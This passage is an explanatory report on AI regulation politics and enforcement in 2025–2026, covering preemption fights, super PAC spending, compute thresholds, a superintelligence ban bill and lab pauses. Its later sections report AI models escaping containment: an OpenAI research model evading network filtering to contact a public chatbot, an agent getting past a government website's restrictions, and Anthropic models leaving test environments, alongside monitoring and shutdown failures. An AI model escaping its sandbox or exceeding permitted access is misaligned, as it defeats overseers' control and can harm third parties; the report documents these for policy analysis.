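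On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The order asked officials to draft a national law that would override state ones, except on subjects such as child safety and the siting of data centres. By then, even supporters of blocking state AI laws wanted to avoid fighting parents and local communities.

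An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends largely on the courts and Congress. EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the FBI's papers on the Clipper chip, has contested every federal move against state AI laws since that December, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in the House, the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's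 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July members of both parties introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require the audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). They ranged from help for the industry to a ban on superintelligence. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a general block on state laws nor a federal safety law for frontier models.

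### Who speaks for the users

Business users took little direct part in these disputes, though others cited them in their arguments. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz spoke for start-ups in 2024, and both make money by investing in them. Manufacturers and other ordinary companies took part mainly through general business associations, as they had in the 1997 letter against key recovery, and no one formed a group like the CFC Alliance.

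Hospitals, banks and law firms had little reason to speak up about SB 1047, because it gave them no duties. Colorado's 2024 AI law, by contrast, covered employers, lenders, landlords and health-care providers that use AI to make important decisions about people. Local businesses pressed for changes themselves because the compliance costs would fall on them directly, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law by several months.

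In California, Li and other academics who depend on open-weight models also wrote and signed their own letters, and their objections were about their own work. They are a small group with a fairly large stake per user, the kind of group Olson expected to organise.

Many of the supporters of restriction who spoke for themselves were workers and families whom AI had harmed or might harm. SAG-AFTRA represents performers whom an AI copy could replace. In September 2025 parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had encouraged their teenage children to kill themselves. Such a parent has much more at stake than a user whose costs would rise 0.1%, and is far more persuasive to a senator than a trade association.

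### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers and investors turned to election spending after the Senate vote. Two networks of super PACs spent most of the money. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to filings reviewed in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

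The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has also given millions to a related non-profit, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

The published totals differ because they cover different things. The Campaign Legal Center found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by September. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That figure leaves out the money they spent on state races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger total of $250 million, but about $170 million of it came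 from the cryptocurrency industry.

More than a quarter of the $79 million went on one contest, the June primary in which Democrats in New York's 12th district chose their candidate. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Several of the other races were much cheaper:

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
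|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with a group that supports data centres | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
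| Nebraska Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent but did not elect an ally. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. In Florida, the network that wants less regulation backed the Democrat and the one that wants more backed the Republican, which suggests that neither side treats regulation as a partisan issue.

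The general election was a poor test of the AI issue. Most Republicans either network supported in close races lost, but Republicans lost in many places that year, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. South Carolina was a slightly better test because the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline", but many things besides AI affected that race too.

Leading the Future was cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million available. It ended with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had "underestimated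 how much the public despises the data center buildout".

Donors were also losing enthusiasm. Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans for a second $25 million gift, calling the subject "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry could easily afford to lobby, as Olson would predict, but its support could embarrass a candidate.

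### Does wide use also create supporters of restriction?

Breadth of use may create supporters of a restriction as well as opponents, because a technology that reaches into every part of life can also cause trouble there. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll consistent with this idea: 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

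Many of the people who want guardrails must also use AI. In a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 60% of American adults said they used AI at least sometimes to look for information. If both polls describe the same public, at most 9% of adults do not want guardrails, so at least 51% both use AI this way and want guardrails. That is at least 85% of these users, so using a technology does not necessarily make people oppose rules for it.

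A poll question about "guardrails" does not mention any drawbacks, and even Leading the Future says it wants a national rulebook. Poll results on particular bills depend heavily on the wording. In 2024, polls for supporters of SB 1047 found roughly 60–70% of Californians in favour. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill as creating a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

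Votes on data centres are firmer evidence, because people had to turn out and the decision had consequences. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Wide use adds directly to this opposition, because more users need more computing, which requires more buildings, power and water.

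Data-centre opponents also change the politics that Wilson described, because some benefits of restriction now go to particular people rather than being spread thinly across the public. A family next to a planned data centre, or an actor whose voice a company could copy, would benefit greatly from a restriction. Unions and neighbourhood groups can organise such people much more easily than safety advocates can organise everyone who might die in a future catastrophe. The dispute has therefore come to look like interest-group politics, with organised camps on both sides.

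Unions, farmers, parents, musicians and computer scientists have all supported restricting frontier AI, a more varied coalition than any of the four earlier technologies produced. Farm antibiotics worried shoppers, and encryption worried police and child-protection groups. The main reason for the difference is probably that AI's many uses can harm people in more ways. Breadth of use matters less when every use causes the same harm, as with CFCs.

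The coalition is wide partly because its members want different things. A town that blocks a data centre may only move it to the next county, and a law against copying singers' voices does not restrict a model that could help someone make a weapon. In 2025 Cruz tried to use exemptions to satisfy parents and musicians and leave the rest of the coalition without allies. This failed because the groups did not trust the wording. A better offer might work, and the 2025 executive order already includes a promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

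Some opponents of regulation also suspect that Anthropic supports it for profit. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers. Large developers can afford lawyers and audits more easily than small ones, but SB 1047 would have exempted almost every small developer and burdened Anthropic. Unlike DuPont, Anthropic has no substitute product that would sell better if frontier AI became illegal. But it markets itself as the careful developer, so it may gain customers when rivals look reckless.

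### After the September resignations

Public fear of AI grew in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also left. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which Solender described as a rare bipartisan moment (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

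The resignations probably strengthened a movement that already existed. Leading the Future had met strong resistance in New York in June, and unions had attacked the Great American AI Act that month. Anger about data centres and jobs had been building for longer. The resignations made fear of catastrophe more prominent in the coalition, gave politicians insiders to quote, and made it harder for companies to say that only outsiders were worried.

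After the election, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. In a letter to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, Senator John Hickenlooper described young people who cannot find a first job, families with rising energy bills and farmers worried about their water (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). He also said that AI could bring breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture. He asked for outside testing of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable, and raised the idea of banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human control.

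Van Hollen answered with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). He cited recent cyber disruptions as a reason to act. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly. On 4 December, the Associated Press described the party's next aim as preventing AI's worst harms (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

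Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Hawley and others could supply some Republican votes, but Trump, who signed the order against state AI laws, can veto any bill that passes. The House majority that backed encryption in 1999 had an easier task because the president could drop the export controls without Congress. Supporters of AI rules need a new law, which a few committee chairmen or a veto can block no matter how many voters support it.

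## Frontier AI: what to exempt and how to enforce it

A law on frontier AI has to specify which systems and activities it covers. Regulators could let asthma inhalers keep their CFCs while banning hairspray, but the same AI model can help one person cook dinner and another write a computer virus. Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line in four other ways, often combining them:

| Line drawn by | Example | What stays outside | Main weakness |
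|---|---|---|---|
| Size or capability | More than 10²⁶ training operations in California | Most models | Smaller models catch up |
| Use | Hiring, lending and other listed uses in the EU | Most everyday uses | The developer cannot know every later use |
| Developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue in California | Start-ups and universities | A small company can also release a dangerous model |
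| Stage | EU exclusion for research before release | Much training and testing | Harm can happen before release |

### Four ways to draw the line

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. Under European Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce its dangers, secure it and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a smaller one as a systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

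California's SB 53, a disclosure law that Governor Newsom signed after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU AI Act's. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

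Compute is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet such laws, relies on their compute thresholds, while its older internal framework looks at capabilities instead. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical", and it began using software tools to monitor every use of Astra. A capability test is more closely tied to the harm, but it can be run only after the model is built, and the developer usually builds the model and runs the test.

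Regulating AI by use most resembles the older cases. The AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, lending and marking exams. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It left the duties on general-purpose models largely unchanged. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Even so, the rules it wanted to delay affect thousands of employers, banks and schools, whereas the rules on general-purpose models affect a few developers.

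China's draft export list of October 2026 treats using a model differently from possessing it. The list covers 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licences. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports an outright ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data.

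The online exemption protects Chinese companies' foreign sales with little loss of control, because the model stays on the company's computers. The open-source exemption resembles the one the United States gave published encryption code in 2000 and has the same weakness. Once a model is public, anyone abroad can copy it and the controls no longer apply. The draft therefore mainly controls models that companies were going to keep private anyway.

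SB 53 also filters by type of developer, placing its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leads TensorFeed to call the law "narrow by design". New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, and exempted universities doing academic research. It also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act close to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

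The AI Act has no general exemption for small companies, but it does exempt open-source developers from most of its documentation requirements. To qualify, a provider must release its model under a free licence and publish the weights (the numbers that training produces). It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

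The last kind of exemption depends on a model's stage of development. Early proposals focused on release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release, and considered licences for developers. The AI Act likewise excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and research and testing before a model reaches the market. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ training operations, so this duty can apply during training.

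METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by a group that evaluates AI models, objects that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves in training or while the company's staff are using it. METR points out that governments require security before a pathogen leaves the laboratory. Several of the incidents in 2026 support this argument, because they happened while companies were training or testing models. SB 53 partly covers the gap by making large developers send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI now goes further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

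### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much broader restriction, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

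In November the magazine Reason argued that the bill would make today's AI a crime. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give that argument some support. They define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition has three loose points:

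- A system that only equals people is covered, although most uses of the word "superintelligence" mean something far beyond them.
- The summary does not specify which people. Current models match an average adult at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, but it is much harder to match the best expert in each.
- "A broad range" could mean ten tasks or ten thousand.

A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams reports that the ban would also cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands. That could include existing models, since a model that is good at breaking into computers could probably disable the shutdown command on a poorly protected computer.

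The sponsors describe a narrower target. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies building "machines humans cannot control", and Sanders told Cappelletti that the worry was a system smarter than people that could act independently of them. The bill's structure supports this narrower reading, because it would be odd to pause advanced AI and then license it if the sponsors thought advanced models were already illegal.

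Courts would start from the wording, however, and a company facing prison terms would not rely on what the sponsors meant. The 2026 gain-of-function policy has a similar problem, and cautious universities are likely to flag harmless work. Exempting models released before a certain date would answer most of Reason's objection. The AI Act has a weaker version of this exemption, which gives models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply.

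In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would apply to a handful of companies, and no ordinary user would lose a product. But it may be hard to decide which work inside those companies the ban covers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI is already speeding up OpenAI's research. An engineer who asks a model to fix a slow piece of training code is technically using AI to build better AI. A workable rule would probably have to limit how much of the process runs without human approval, and an inspector could check that only by examining how the company works.

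### Today's models as the substitute

The best argument that a limit on frontier AI need not provoke its users is that they would keep the models they already have, which have produced the benefits of AI so far. Today's models would be the substitute for tomorrow's. A lawyer who saves ten hours a week with a current model, and would save fifteen with the next, would miss out on five hours she never had, and few people campaign over a loss of that kind. Most of the organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey had not yet spread AI throughout their business, so they could go on gaining from current models for years.

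A limit on new models would therefore impose its most obvious costs on developers and their investors, since the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on what their future models will earn. Those companies are few, rich and already organised, and they would oppose the limit, but with fewer allies than if the government were taking a chatbot away from a billion people.

One objection is that a general model's uses cannot be separated, so a limit on the next model withholds its help with cancer research along with its help with weapons. A developer can partly avoid this problem by choosing who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. This keeps the model from most criminals, but the company still has to train and store it, and the risks METR describes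 arise at those stages.

Companies keep retraining current models to fix errors and improve safety, so a law has to define when an update becomes a new model. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Without such a rule, a developer could turn an exempt model into a frontier one in small steps.

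The second objection is that future benefits count too, and they may be far larger than one generation's improvement. Suppose AI is worth V₀ a year to its users now and will eventually be worth V₁ a year. If a pause moves every later improvement back by T years, the total loss is

T × (V₁ − V₀),

however quickly the improvements would have come. If AI were worth $1 trillion a year now and $5 trillion in the end, a two-year pause would cost 2 × $4 trillion, or $8 trillion. Counting only the next model, worth perhaps an extra $0.5 trillion a year, would put the cost at $1 trillion. The figures are invented, and the formula ignores any accident that the pause prevents, which is the reason for having one. But it explains how a pause could be very expensive and still meet little resistance from users. Much of the loss would fall on people who do not know what they would have gained, such as patients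 whose disease a later model would have helped to cure.

The third objection concerns speed. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI still described Astra as an upcoming model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports that on 29 September the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra on many tests at a fifth of the cost. If the frontier becomes ordinary that quickly, a law that limits "the most capable models" will soon leave out models as strong as the ones that worried lawmakers. If the law instead sets a fixed threshold, ordinary products will eventually cross it, and their users will have a reason to object.

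If cheap models keep improving while the largest training runs are on hold, users lose less from the limit, which makes it easier to pass. But the limit also protects the public less.

### What kept running in September 2026

An incident at OpenAI provided a small, unplanned test of this argument. On 20 September 2026 one of its research models, which was supposed to work only with a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model), according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

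| Activity | During the pause |
|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Stopped |
| Testing them, or running them with tools, in research | Stopped |
| ChatGPT and the public programming interface | Continued |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model | Went ahead on 29 September |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back |

OpenAI's products kept running because the pause applied only to internal research, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). Its developer conference also remained scheduled. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Users therefore had to wait for one new model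 but received another.

An earlier slowdown followed the same pattern. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned run while smaller training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that the new security rules caused "great cost and delays" in research. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

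The two pauses are good evidence that a company can stop frontier training without switching off its products, but weak evidence about a long halt. Neither lasted more than two weeks, which is too short for customers to miss a new generation of models, and GPT-6.1 Sol was presumably almost finished when the September pause began. After a year-long halt, there would be no finished models left to release. Safety work can also take staff away from products. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic's models escaped from test environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training.

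A voluntary pause also leaves rivals free to continue. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By late September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed him, but their agreement helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). DuPont wanted a treaty in 1986 partly so that its competitors would face the same limits, and OpenAI's position is similar. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, and developers would have to prove their safeguards at each one before going further. One measure would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not specified the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

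### Finding a forbidden training run

Large training runs are about as easy to find as CFC plants were. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With servers and cooling they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 or so American homes. Newer chips need less space and power for the same work, but nobody trains a model of this size in a garage.

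The supply chain is even narrower. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A government can use records of who bought the chips to work out where to look for frontier AI developers. American limits on selling advanced chips to China have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, AsiaOne reports, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them.

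Governments could also restrict data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passed safeguards. This would be easy to enforce because data centres are hard to hide. But they also run existing products, so growing demand would eventually make those products slower or more expensive. Limiting only the next models avoids this, which is its main political advantage.

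Copies of a model are much harder to control than its training. The weights are a file, and anyone who steals or downloads them can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A law can stop a company from publishing new weights, but it cannot recall those already published, just as American export controls could not recall Zimmermann's encryption program.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens a compute threshold further. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, one four-millionth of California's threshold. The resulting model beat an OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics, four months after OpenAI released it. This comparison overstates what distillation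 achieved, because Alibaba had already used far more compute to train the original model and mathematics is only one skill. Still, a limit on large runs cannot by itself stop the skills of a large model from spreading to smaller ones. The RAISE Act as first passed tried to address this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but Muennighoff's team spent far less than that.

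Training also comes to need less compute without any copying. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10). A fixed threshold therefore covers any particular capability only temporarily, for roughly two years per factor of ten between the threshold and the compute first needed. A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but every reduction would bring in more developers, including universities and start-ups with little money for compliance.

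Inside the companies, enforcement depends largely on what they detect and report. Fortune (2026) reports that procedures OpenAI announced in August required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A month later, when the research model got out, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI now says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

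Outsiders may learn of a failure long after it happens. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline might not have applied even if the incident had happened in California, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

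Monitoring stations in other countries exposed the illegal CFC-11 factories by detecting their gas. A forbidden training run releases no gas that distant stations could detect. Inspectors could look for its chips and electricity use, but from outside, a data centre that trains a new model looks much the same as one that answers customers' questions. To tell them apart, a regulator would need access to the company's records or staff inside the building.
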